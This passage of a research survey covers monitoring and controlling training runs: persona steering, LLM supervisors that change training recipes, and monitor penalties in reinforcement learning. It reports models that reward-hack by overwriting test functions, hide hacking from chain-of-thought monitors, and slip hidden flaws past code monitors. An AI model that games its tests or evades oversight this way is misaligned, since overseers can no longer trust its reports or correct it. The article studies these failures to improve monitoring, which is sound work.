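| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering cut misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 96.6%, and the model also gave fewer incoherent answers. The last two columns measure how well the model learned what its data taught. Steering weakened this learning considerably on three of the four datasets. The data here taught something bad, but a defence that blocks such learning could also block useful learning. Each figure comes from a single run.

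Steering badly hurt performance in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 66.3% of a set of mathematics problems before training and 90.7% after ordinary training. It solved only 66.0% after training with weak steering, and 38.3% after training with the strength used in the other tests. This may be because the steered model writes its own training examples, so it learns to solve problems with the vector present and then does badly once the vector is removed.

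The same study found an alternative that avoids most of these problems. Mixing in 5% extra examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them low probability, cut misaligned answers to general questions by 94.3% without weakening what the model learned from its data. A version with randomly chosen examples left accuracy in reinforcement learning at 91.3%. To use this method, a monitor needs permission to change the training data but not the model's activations.

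In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects that ordinary tests would miss. They fine-tuned three models on data that directly taught them to flatter or make things up, using a range of steering strengths. Within each range, general knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points, so the models appeared intact. But how readily they refused harmful requests changed, sometimes by a lot.

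With the vector against making things up, the success rate of a standard set of attacks fell from 72.3% to 4.4% on one model and from 61.0% to 22.0% on another. The tendency to make things up fell much less and stayed at 70% or above on all three models. Fine-tuning on this data had apparently made the models much less likely to refuse, and steering may have counteracted that. With the vector against flattery, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one model. On another, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while results on a different safety test improved.

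These are also single runs, so the small changes may be noise. The largest are less likely to be, and a monitor that checked only the target trait and general knowledge would have missed them. Steering suppressed the traits less completely here than it did on Kaczér and colleagues' general questions. It may be better at preventing side effects of the data than traits the data directly train, though the two studies used different data and steering strengths.

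### The full loop

In all of these steering experiments, the vector was present from the first step to the last, whatever the model was doing. A monitor would switch it on only in response to a measurement. Barez and colleagues set out a general loop for such interventions:

1. Measure a chosen quantity at checkpoints, such as a test score or a feature of the activations.
2. Set its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
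3. Make that response when it does, for example by filtering data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Test the model again, to confirm that the unwanted capability has gone and does not return as training continues.

They find that no published system runs this whole loop at scale. Persona vectors provide a tool for each step during fine-tuning, but researchers have tested these tools separately.

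The survey's finding holds for behavioural failures, but a narrow numerical version of the loop already works at full scale in Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Its developers chose a quantity and a limit, QK-Clip made the correction automatically, and the next batch showed whether the scores had come down. The survey is concerned with what models learn to do, and its last step requires evidence about the capability itself. QK-Clip only remeasures the score it has just reduced.

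### Why success is hard to see

A single run can show what follows an alarm when the monitor intervenes or when it doesn't, but not both. If a monitor responds to 100 alarms and no failure follows, it may have prevented anywhere from none to 100 failures. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would have reoffended on bail only if the judge grants bail.

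Successful interventions also make good forecasts look bad. Suppose that 20 of 100 alarms are right and that acting on them prevents 90% of the failures. Only two failures then follow, so the precision calculated from the log is 2%, when the true figure is 20%. If each failure would lose 20 hours, a team that trusted the log would spend at most about 22 minutes on each alarm, although up to 216 minutes would be worthwhile.

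The error gets worse if the team retrains the forecaster on that log. The forecaster would learn that the warning signs are usually harmless and stop raising alarms, and the failures would return. This is an example of performative prediction, where a forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

### Branches, withheld responses and silent trials

The most direct way to tell whether an intervention helped is to save a checkpoint when the alarm sounds and continue two copies of the run from it, one with the intervention and one without. The team can run the copy without the intervention later, on spare machines, if it keeps the checkpoint and the order of the data.

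The cost depends on how long the failure takes to appear. In the example run, at 10 seconds per step and $2,000 an hour, a 400-step branch costs about $2,200 and is long enough to show whether a spike passes. At 18% precision, the team would need about 56 of these branches to see ten failures, for a total of about $125,000. A 1,500-step branch to follow a slower failure costs about $8,300.

Comparing only one pair of branches can also be misleading, because small numerical differences may determine whether a spike occurs, as the K2 Team found when it made repeated attempts from one checkpoint. Xie and colleagues reduced this problem in some of their tests by making the two runs identical up to the intervention, which was the only deliberate difference between them.

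Another remedy is for the monitor to withhold its response to some alarms at random, perhaps one in ten. The team would then compare how often failures follow alarms with and without a response. If the failure rate is p without the response and p(1 − a) with it, the difference is p × a, which is the quantity used in the cost rule.

Withholding a response is cheap when a rollback limits the damage. With the earlier figures of 18% precision, half the loss averted and 46 minutes per failure, each withheld response wastes about 4 minutes on average, which costs $140. But if the monitor withholds its response to only 20 of 200 alarms, the estimate of p has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Withholding half of the responses would reduce that to about 7.5 points. The alarms within a run also affect one another, because each response changes the weights that later alarms depend on.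 And no team should deliberately let a failure continue if it could cause harm outside the run, for instance through an agent with internet access.

In a silent trial, the forecaster records its alarms but nothing acts on them, so the run is unaffected. The team later checks which alarms came before a failure. The trial needs little beyond the computation for the forecasts, but it prevents no failures. The engineers should not see the alarms during the run, since they might act on them and bring back the original problem.

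A silent trial measures p but not a. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a silent trial would have shown that the alarm was early and accurate, but not that clipping would work and a lower learning rate would fail. So it makes sense to run the forecaster silently first, then compare responses on branches of small runs. Only after that should the monitor act on a large run, with some responses withheld at random.

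### Designing the instability out

A team can avoid forecasting altogether if it removes the cause of the failure before training starts. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, analysed why gradients in a transformer suddenly grow. Each part of a layer adds its output to a signal that also passes straight through. For one such part, the factor by which it can enlarge the gradient is at most about

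1 + Cσ₁σ₂/σₓ

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the entries in the layer's two weight matrices, σₓ is the typical size of the signal passing through it, and C depends on the layer's width. Common settings keep the weights small, but they also make the signal small. In a model of width 2,048, the signal's entries start at about 0.014. Multiplying them by the square root of the width raises them to about 0.63, which makes the second term up to 45 times smaller in the first layer.

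In a 1.7-billion-weight model with the usual settings, the loss spiked early and exploded at about step 13,000. Models that met both conditions, small weights and a large enough signal, had no spikes. Takase and colleagues tested models with 350 million and 1.7 billion weights, so these results don't show that the same fix is enough for models hundreds of times larger.

The usual design alternative to QK-Clip is QK normalisation, but the Kimi Team could not use it with Kimi K2's form of attention. In *Controlling changes to attention logits*, Anson and Aitchison (2025) instead lower the learning rates of the query and key weights. If the key weights double in size, the same change to the query weights moves the scores twice as far, so halving the query learning rate cancels the increase. They report that this outperformed QK-Clip with the same form of attention as Kimi K2.

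A design change has no false alarms, but any slowdown it causes applies to every step. The first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run had 29 rollbacks in 210,000 steps. At 46 minutes each, the rollbacks would take about 22 hours, or 4% of the 583 hours that 210,000 steps would take in the example run. A design that prevented all of them would save time only if it slowed training by less than about 4%.

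Teams can also try to prevent behavioural failures by removing training data. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not learn the targeted knowledge, and it was hard to teach them it later through fine-tuning. But removing data can unexpectedly change what a model learns from the rest. In another study covered in their survey, deleting some people's personal information from the training data made the model more likely to memorise the personal information that remained.

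## Supervisors that change the training recipe while a run is going

QK-Clip can only shrink two sets of weights, and QK-Guard can only switch on one kind of normalisation. Both address a failure that their designers already understood. A more general supervisor would read many measurements, work out what is going wrong and adjust whichever part of the recipe seems responsible, such as the learning rate, the data mixture or the reward. Engineers often do this by hand, and since 2025 several groups have tried using language models to do it.

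### A control server and its trials

Zhang and colleagues built a control server that passes commands to the training program and sends losses and gradient norms back to every connected person or program. Each command names an operation and its arguments. The server queues the command, and the training program carries it out between gradient steps, so no change arrives in the middle of an update. When a command loads an earlier checkpoint, training can continue as a new branch with its own history. The server also logs every intervention, so another team can replay a run that somebody steered by hand.

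In the first trial, a human expert watched GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, train on Wikipedia text and reduced the learning rate when the training loss oscillated. In the comparison run, the learning rate started at 10⁻⁵ and fell steadily to zero. The expert's run finished with a lower validation loss (the loss on held-out text).

The second trial replaced the expert with o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues deliberately set the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻³, 500 times the earlier starting value, and removed the schedule. At every step, o4-mini received the recent losses and learning rates and had to answer "double", "half" or "same". o4-mini cut the rate, and training recovered. A run that kept the excessive rate converged poorly.

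Both trials show that the control channel works and that changes made through it can improve a run. They are much weaker evidence of the supervisor's judgement. Nine halvings take 5 × 10⁻³ to just below 10⁻⁵, so a program that ignored the log and returned "half" nine times would also have reached a sensible rate. That program would be a better baseline than a learning rate nobody would choose. The test should also include healthy runs, where the right answer is "same". The human trial had a more reasonable baseline, but the expert could tune the learning rate throughout the run, while the fixed schedule got one attempt.

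A third trial changed the training data. NeuralOS is a model that imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen image. Over 14 days, Zhang and colleagues collected 746 recordings of people using its public demo and fed them into a continuing training run, which sent updated checkpoints back to the demo. Opening the web browser usually failed before this and typically worked afterwards. The evidence is a set of before-and-after examples, but it shows how wide such a server's scope can be, since visitors' clicks changed the weights of the model they were using.

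### Reasoning and permission as separate steps

Zhang and colleagues describe no limits on the values a command may set. Rao and Advani built their AI Training Manager around such limits. Each decision goes through six steps:

1. The training program sends the current settings, recent measurements and evaluations, and a record of earlier decisions and what followed them.
2. A reasoning model, GPT-5.4, judges whether to act. If so, it chooses a change and writes down the effect it expects and which measurements should show it.
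3. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, turns the decision into a structured command. It receives no telemetry, because its job is to translate the decision without making a new diagnosis.
4. Ordinary code checks that the command has the right format, concerns a permitted control, stays within that control's absolute range and does not move it too far at once. Some actions have further conditions.
5. If the output is invalid, the system asks once more and then does nothing.
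6. The training program checks any conditions again against the current state of the run and applies the change between steps. It discards an answer that arrives too late.

Training continues while the models work. In the experiment on children's stories, the system sent a request 100 steps before each evaluation and accepted the answer for up to 500 steps. Two of the 57 requests in that experiment produced invalid output, and in those cases the run kept its existing settings. No answer in any experiment arrived too late to be used.

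The intervention surface is the list of controls with their limits. One numerical limit restricts how much a control can change at each decision, and the other sets the range it must stay within. Suppose the learning rate starts at 10⁻³, may range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and can at most halve or double at each decision. With one decision every 500 steps, a supervisor with a wrong diagnosis needs seven decisions, spread over 3,000 steps, to reach the bottom of the range, and an engineer might notice in that time. The absolute range is still needed to limit the total change, because each story run had 19 decisions, and 19 halvings would divide the learning rate by more than 500,000.

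Doing nothing is a sensible default when the run is healthy and the supervisor's output is garbled. It is less safe after a change meant to be temporary. If the supervisor cuts the learning rate to a tenth of its value to get past a difficult stretch and then stops responding, the run stays at the lower rate. Giving each change an expiry time would solve this, provided the earlier setting is safe to return to.

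### Results from induced failures

Rao and Advani tested the system on failures they had created, with three random seeds per condition. In the story experiment, the model had too little data and memorised it. The supervisor could change the learning rate and two settings that discourage memorising: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. It could also change how much a side task, detecting dialogue in a story, counted in training.

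In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The aggressive recipe had ten times the healthy learning rate, too much exploration and a low penalty for collisions. The conservative recipe had a tenth of the healthy rate, little exploration and a high penalty. The supervisor received the same instructions for both recipes. The table gives means and standard deviations.

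| Experiment and measure | Stressed recipe | With supervisor | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: validation loss (lower is better) | 1.971 ± 0.331 | 0.900 ± 0.096 | 0.663 ± 0.095 |
| Aggressive robot recipe: safe success | 0.121 ± 0.019 | 0.764 ± 0.037 | 0.695 ± 0.037 |
| Conservative robot recipe: safe success | 0.413 ± 0.036 | 0.705 ± 0.021 | 0.695 ± 0.037 |

The reference run for the stories used ten times as much data, and the one for the robot used the healthy recipe. The improvements over the stressed recipes are much too large to come from the choice of seeds, but the supervisor's advantage over the healthy recipe is not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference between 0.764 and 0.695 is about 2.3 standard errors, and with three seeds on each side it would need to be about 2.8.

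The supervisor lowered the learning rate of the aggressive policy and raised that of the conservative one, and both ended between about 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. These opposite corrections are the best evidence that it used its telemetry, since a rule that always lowers the rate would have rescued only the aggressive policy. However, the healthy value of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is common in this kind of training, so a language model might move unusual settings towards familiar ones without using the telemetry. Rao and Advani point out that the supervisor did not just restore the healthy recipe. In the aggressive runs, for example, it left the reward for progress at its stressed value. A test on a task whose best settings are unusual would better distinguish use of telemetry from a preference for familiar settings.

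The supervisor also recorded a prediction for each change, and a script later checked whether the predicted mechanism appeared and whether performance followed the predicted course. Of 86 predictions in the robot runs, 64 met both criteria, 21 met only one and 1 met neither. Of nine predictions in the story runs, five met both, three met only one and one met neither.

These figures measure agreement, which is weaker than evidence that the changes caused the improvement. If performance would rise over 75% of the intervals whatever the supervisor did, a supervisor that always predicted a rise would be right about performance 75% of the time. Rao and Advani present the figures as descriptive, partly because the outcomes within a run depend on one another. Continuing a second copy of the run without the change, as in the branch tests described earlier, would come closer to measuring the change's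 effect.

### The missing competitors

The supervisor reduced the final validation loss in the story experiment by 54.3%, but that is relative to the final loss of a run that early stopping would have ended sooner. The lowest loss in that run is a more useful baseline.

Rao and Advani did not compare the supervisor with a handcrafted controller either. They concede that such a controller is simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable when engineers know the failure, its signal and its remedy in advance. They expect a general reasoner to do best in long runs with many interacting objectives and controls, but they have not yet tested this.

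Experiments on choosing settings for separate runs suggest that the missing competitors matter. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours each to improve a small language model through five-minute trials. The score was the number of bits the model needs per byte of text, so lower is better, and every method started near 0.991. A standard statistical method that tracks which settings have worked reached 0.977. A 27-billion-weight language model tuning the same 14 settings reached 0.990, worse than picking settings at random (0.987).

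Two of the language-model methods were given the full history of trials, yet 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random choice and 11% for the statistical method. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble tracking the state of a search. Their best results came from a hybrid in which a classical optimizer tracked the search and passed a summary to a language model on 30% of the trials. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model, the hybrid reached 0.974. These were separate short trials, so the result may not carry over to one long run, but the hybrid is an obvious design to try there.

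*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for language models in reinforcement learning. The system, built at Amazon, trains a model in phases. After each phase, an agent reads the training curves, proposes new settings and picks the checkpoint to continue from. Another agent stops branches that look unlikely to beat the best one so far. On four tasks with a 4-billion-weight model, the system beat a grid search, which tries fixed combinations of settings, by 6% to 15%.

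It is less clear how much of that gain depends on monitoring each run. Fang and colleagues took the schedule their system had found for a music-theory task and replayed it unchanged on three other tasks. It scored 58.3% on science questions, against 58.5% for the adaptive search, and 41.3% on chemistry, against 40.5%. It scored well below the search only on questions about research papers, with 36.2% against 42.6%. A live supervisor should therefore also have to outperform a fixed schedule that changes several settings partway through.

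### A permitted change can still be a bad one

The check in the AI Training Manager tests whether an action is allowed, not whether the diagnosis behind it is right. It might also pass a mistranslated decision. If GPT-5.4 decides to lower a setting by 20% and the smaller model writes a command that lowers it to 20% of its current value, the check will catch the error only if the larger change breaks a limit.

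Reward weights show the problem most clearly. Suppose the arm earns b for a safe success and loses p for a collision. A direct route succeeds 80% of the time and collides 20% of the time, while a cautious route succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise runs out of time. Leaving out the other parts of the reward, the average rewards are

direct: 0.8b − 0.2p, cautious: 0.5b

so training favours the direct route when p is below 1.5b. With b = 10, raising the penalty from 14 to 16 is a small change that could easily pass both limits, yet it reverses which behaviour training favours.

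The supervisor made much larger changes than this. In the aggressive runs, it raised the collision penalty from 1 to 10, which matched the success bonus. The healthy recipe also sets the two equal, at 5 each. In the conservative runs, the penalty stayed between 25 and 35 while the bonus rose only from 2.5 to between 3 and 5, so the penalty was still at least five times the bonus. Both groups reached similar rates of safe success with quite different collision penalties.

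In the example of the two routes, an evaluation with fixed definitions of success and collision, like Rao and Advani's, would correctly show fewer successes and fewer collisions after the penalty rose. It would not show whether the designers wanted to give up those successes to avoid collisions. Narrower permissions could let the supervisor change the learning rate freely but require a person to approve changes to the ratio of penalty to bonus.

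### Acting again before the first change shows

A supervisor can also make a series of reasonable changes too quickly. Suppose a run's learning rate is 8 × 10⁻⁴, twice what it should be. The supervisor checks a smoothed loss every 100 steps, but a change takes 300 steps to show up in it.

| Step | What the smoothed loss shows | Action | Learning rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Too high | Halve | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
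| 1,100 | Still too high | Halve | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,200 | Still too high | Halve | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,300 | The first halving takes effect | None | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first halving was correct and the other two were responses to old information. They leave the rate at one eighth of its starting value and a quarter of what the run needs. In general, if a change takes d steps to show and the supervisor acts every T steps, it can act ⌈d/T⌉ times before it sees the first result, where the brackets mean rounding up. The learning rate is then

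η × 2^(−⌈d/T⌉)

Slow learning may take even longer to recognise than an unstable loss, so the supervisor could double the learning rate too many times when raising it again.

One remedy is to make the supervisor wait 300 steps after each change, although a run that is really diverging may fail before then. Another is to limit the size of each change. If each decision can lower the rate by at most 21%, three in a row cut it by only about half. A third is to tell the supervisor what it has already done and when to expect the result, as Rao and Advani's record of earlier decisions does.

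Rao and Advani tested the effect of that record by removing it from one run with the aggressive robot recipe, while still giving the supervisor the current measurements and settings. The supervisor intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 in the three standard runs. It kept reducing exploration and raising the collision penalty before earlier changes could show their effect, and safe success finished at 0.656 instead of 0.764.

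The change in behaviour is striking and fits the delay example. The drop in performance is weaker evidence, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the usual spread, and a single run that far below their average could easily be chance.

Even with the record, the timing in the story experiment left the supervisor little evidence for its next decision. The request at step 900 went out before the evaluation at step 1,000. If the answer arrived at step 950, that evaluation would reflect only 50 steps under the new settings, but it would still be the latest one available for the next request at step 1,400. The supervisor would also have up-to-date training losses, but those are a poor guide to overfitting. It would not see the evaluation at step 1,500, the first to reflect several hundred steps under the new settings, until step 1,900.

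Fang and colleagues' system made a similar mistake and then corrected it. To make training more conservative in the music-theory task, the agent simultaneously lowered the learning rate, clipped gradients harder and doubled the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The validation score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. In the next phase the agent reversed the main restrictions, and the score rose to 83.0%. Because the system evaluated each phase before proposing the next, it could detect that the combination had failed, but it couldn't determine which change was responsible because they were all made together.

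### How laboratories used models to watch training in 2026

Public accounts from companies describe models that mostly diagnose problems and advise people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for that release. Codex tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes and built tools that helped researchers compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones. The team also used early versions of the new model to debug its own training. They let the model adjust the number of machines serving users as traffic changed, which gave it some direct control over computing capacity but not over the training recipe.

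Seven months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) listed monitoring runs among the uses of agents that had grown most noticeably since January. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitoring missed failures or raised false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how reliable it is.

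*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026), from the chip company AMD, describes a more structured arrangement. A database collects measurements from the processors, the network and the training run, and coding agents interpret them by following written diagnostic procedures. These procedures can include what engineers already know about common faults, so the agents have less to work out themselves.

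### Errors shared by a supervisor and its trainee

When a supervisor comes from the same family as the model in training, or is an earlier version of it, the two may share blind spots. This matters little if the supervisor only reads the loss, which ordinary code computes, but much more if it judges answers or programs the model has written.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if their errors had been random. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often. When one model judged the answers of a less accurate one, it overstated that model's accuracy, because it marked wrong answers correct when it would have given them itself. This effect was stronger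 when both models came from the same company. The same problem applies to a strong supervisor that monitors a weaker model from the same company.

Choosing a supervisor from another company may help less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.56. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth gives

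n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The formula measures independent information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. In a wider comparison, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of several Gemini models from Google.

Errors were much less correlated between leading models and smaller open ones, at about 0.07. Suppose a model's judgements are wrong 8% of the time. A second leading model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56 would miss about 60% of those mistakes. A small model that errs 34% of the time, as the open ones did on average, would miss only about 45%, but it would also object to about a third of the correct judgements. Its objections might justify a closer look, but a supervisor that changed the recipe after each one would interfere far too often.

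A supervisor may also be too lenient towards its own earlier decisions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studied how a model's judgement of an action changes when the context implies that the model itself took it, and found the largest effects for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. Rao and Advani's script avoids this problem when it compares expected with measured effects after a run. During the run, however, the supervisor reads a history of its own interventions before each new decision. Listing these interventions without saying who made them might make the supervisor more willing to reverse a bad one, with little risk of bringing back the overcorrection that the history prevents.

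## What happens when the monitor's verdict feeds back into learning

A supervisor that changes the learning rate affects what a model learns only indirectly. A team can give a monitor much more influence by putting its verdict into the reward, so that each update pushes the model away from whatever the monitor flags. Sometimes this produces the behaviour the team wanted, but it can also teach the model to avoid being flagged while behaving as badly as before. In that case, a lack of flags is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

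### The penalised objective

Write τ for an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. R(τ) is its reward, and M(τ) is the monitor's verdict, 1 for a flag and 0 for none. With a penalty of weight λ, training adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

R(τ) − λM(τ)

Suppose the task is to write a program that passes some tests. A correct program earns R. A program that cheats the tests earns R − λ if the monitor flags it, but if the monitor misses it, it earns R, the same as a correct program. Raising λ doesn't separate the undetected cheat from the correct program, because the penalty applies to neither.

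The average rewards do differ, because honest attempts often fail. Let p be the share of honest attempts that succeed, q the share of cheating attempts that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. If cheating always passes the tests, an honest attempt earns pR − λf on average and a cheating one earns R − λq. Honesty pays better when

λ(q − f) > (1 − p)R

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives figures for a 4-billion-weight model that solves programming problems. The model earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing the tests, and it loses 3 if the monitor flags it. Its honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating attempts and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, cheating earns 0.8 points on average and an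 honest attempt earns 1.25. But if the catch rate falls below 75% and the false alarm rate stays the same, cheating earns more on average, even if the monitor still catches most cheating attempts.

What a model learns also depends on what it tries, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the model made 256 attempts per step, and at the start about 20% of them, or 51, solved the problem. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark with the same model and a similar flaw in the tests, found that before training the model cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of attempts. At that rate, there would be about one such attempt every four steps, and a monitor that missed 10% of them would let one through about every 43 steps. Honest solutions are therefore rewarded many times before a cheat is likely to get past the monitor.

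A single cheat that the monitor misses can still have a large effect. These experiments use GRPO, which samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its score is above the group's average. If 15 of 16 answers fail and the other cheats without being flagged, its score is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If seven honest answers also succeed, the cheating answer's score is only 1 standard deviation above. Cheating therefore gets its strongest reinforcement on problems that the model can't solve. In Wong and colleagues' tests, all the unmonitored runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on an easier set.

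A model can exploit the monitor's mistakes only if they follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping some correct verdicts. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

### Five uses of a verdict

Selection pressure on the monitor is how strongly training favours models that the monitor does not flag, whether or not they behave well. The table ranks five uses of a verdict from weakest to strongest pressure, for a run of 400 steps with 256 episodes per step.

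| Use of the verdict | What it changes | Verdicts that affect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Record it | Nothing, unless people choose between models by it | 0 |
| Halt the run once | Whether training continues | 1 |
| Repair the environment | The task or its tests | One or a few per repair |
| Discard flagged episodes | Which episodes the model learns from | Up to 102,400 |
| Penalise flagged episodes | The reward of each episode | Up to 102,400 |

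Recording keeps the measurement independent of training (see the section on monitors that only record). Repairing the environment puts relatively little pressure on the model to evade the monitor, because the repair also covers cases the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of the episodes that exploit a flaw in the tests. Once engineers fix the flaw, exploiting it no longer earns the reward, even in the other 40%. Some pressure remains because flaws the monitor never reveals stay open.

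Discarding flagged episodes and penalising them use the same number of verdicts but affect the model differently. Suppose a batch contains ten cheating episodes and the monitor flags nine. If the team discards the nine, the tenth still earns its reward, and nothing pushes the model away from cheating. If the team penalises the nine, the penalties discourage cheating in general, probably including the tenth episode's kind if it is similar. But the model is also rewarded for whatever distinguishes the tenth from the rest, so penalising suppresses cheating more than discarding does but also rewards evasion more.

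Discarding also has side effects. According to the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let one model learn to hack, removed the hacks from its episodes, and found that a second model trained on the rest still learned to hack.

### Restarting until a run passes

Halting a run once creates little selection pressure for models whose cheating the monitor misses. But a team that keeps restarting until the monitor raises no alarm is using the monitor's verdict to choose a model. Suppose that every run ends in cheating and the monitor misses 10% of cheating runs. There is a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs passes, and the team would keep the first that does.

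A cheating detector is only a proxy, so a run can pass it and still be bad. Automatic rollback after a loss spike avoids this problem, even when the K2 Team's monitor retries forty times, because the loss is what the team directly wants to control.

Choosing by a monitor is nevertheless much safer than training on it, as an example by Matt MacDermott, which the essay recounts, makes clear. Suppose that 10% of a team's training methods produce a model that behaves as intended. A test passes 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones, but a model can easily learn to get around it. If the team penalises failing the test, all the models learn to pass, and the chance that a given one is good stays near 10%. If the team tries methods at random and discards every model that fails, the chance that a surviving model is good is

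(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

This takes between five and six training runs on average. If only 1% of the methods were good, the same procedure would take about nine, and only 8% of the survivors would be good. Restarting therefore works better if the team makes good behaviour more likely between attempts, such as by repairing the tests.

### Penalising what a model writes while it reasons

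Many recent models write out a chain of thought (CoT), intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that this reasoning stays informative when training never penalises it, because training then favours whatever reasoning best helps the model reach a high-scoring answer.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and had a second language model read its chain of thought for signs of reward hacking. They penalised the reasoning that the second model flagged. The signs largely disappeared from the reasoning, but the model kept hacking at a substantial rate.

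Josh Levy, commenting on the study, objected that its monitor read only the model's reasoning, not its actions. The easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty was therefore to change its reasoning. Baker and colleagues designed the setup this way to isolate the pressure on the chain of thought, so the result is weak evidence about how a monitor that sees everything would work.

An experiment at Anthropic supports Levy's point. Researchers rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for putting hidden flaws into code without setting off a monitor. The model learned to use its reasoning for this when it trained against a monitor of its code alone or a monitor of its reasoning. With both monitors in place, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed without setting off the reasoning monitor. This is encouraging, but it concerns one model, and a more capable one might evade both monitors.

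### Trials on programming tasks

*Steering RL Training* compared penalising flagged answers with discarding them, with three runs per condition. The model could earn full reward by replacing the function that tested its answers. Without a monitor, the model found this flaw in every run after about 80 to 100 steps, and the finished models exploited it on 79% of problems. With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalties kept the rate near zero and discarding kept it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw.

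With less accurate monitors, penalising episodes still suppressed cheating better than discarding them. Only one penalised run ended with cheating above 20%, compared with four runs that discarded episodes. But penalties also harmed the model's programming ability slightly more, probably because the monitor penalised some good solutions. Discarding can fail when the monitor removes many good episodes by mistake, because the batch shrinks and each cheating episode the monitor misses has more influence on the update.

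One penalty used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe was right only about 80% of the time, yet none of the three runs with this penalty ended in cheating. With so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

Wong and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, with ten runs per condition, and got much worse results. Most runs penalised by a probe or a language-model judge ended in cheating. This may be partly because the earlier probe was trained on answers to the same kind of problem, while Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on other datasets.

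Wong and colleagues then trained a probe on cheating episodes from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as the penalty, none ended in cheating. The new probe also suppressed cheating on seven new runs, but changes in the model's activations weakened it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores for the same text were on average 0.32 lower with the trained model's activations than with the original model's. The standard probe's scores fell by about as much. A monitor can therefore deteriorate even in a run where cheating is suppressed.

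Penalty strength involves the same trade-off. Light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop cheating. When penalties were proportional to the monitor's score and had double the usual weight, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers. Discarding the episodes a probe flagged left its readings of the activations intact, but models still cheated in ways the probe had never detected.

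Better designs did help on two other tasks. In one, a model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in the other it could gain by inventing facts for a biography. A stronger judge, a lower threshold for flags and easier problems cut reward hacking by 23 percentage points on the diagnosis task and 86 on the biography task, compared with no monitor. The best probe design cut it by only 9 points on the biography task.

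### How heavy the penalty has to be

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a clearer success in *HACKTRACE*. They trained an 8-billion-weight model with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, minus λ times a monitor's score between 0 and 1. The monitor read activations that the model had already computed while writing its program. The table gives results on new problems from one set of experiments, with 16 runs for each penalty.

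| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

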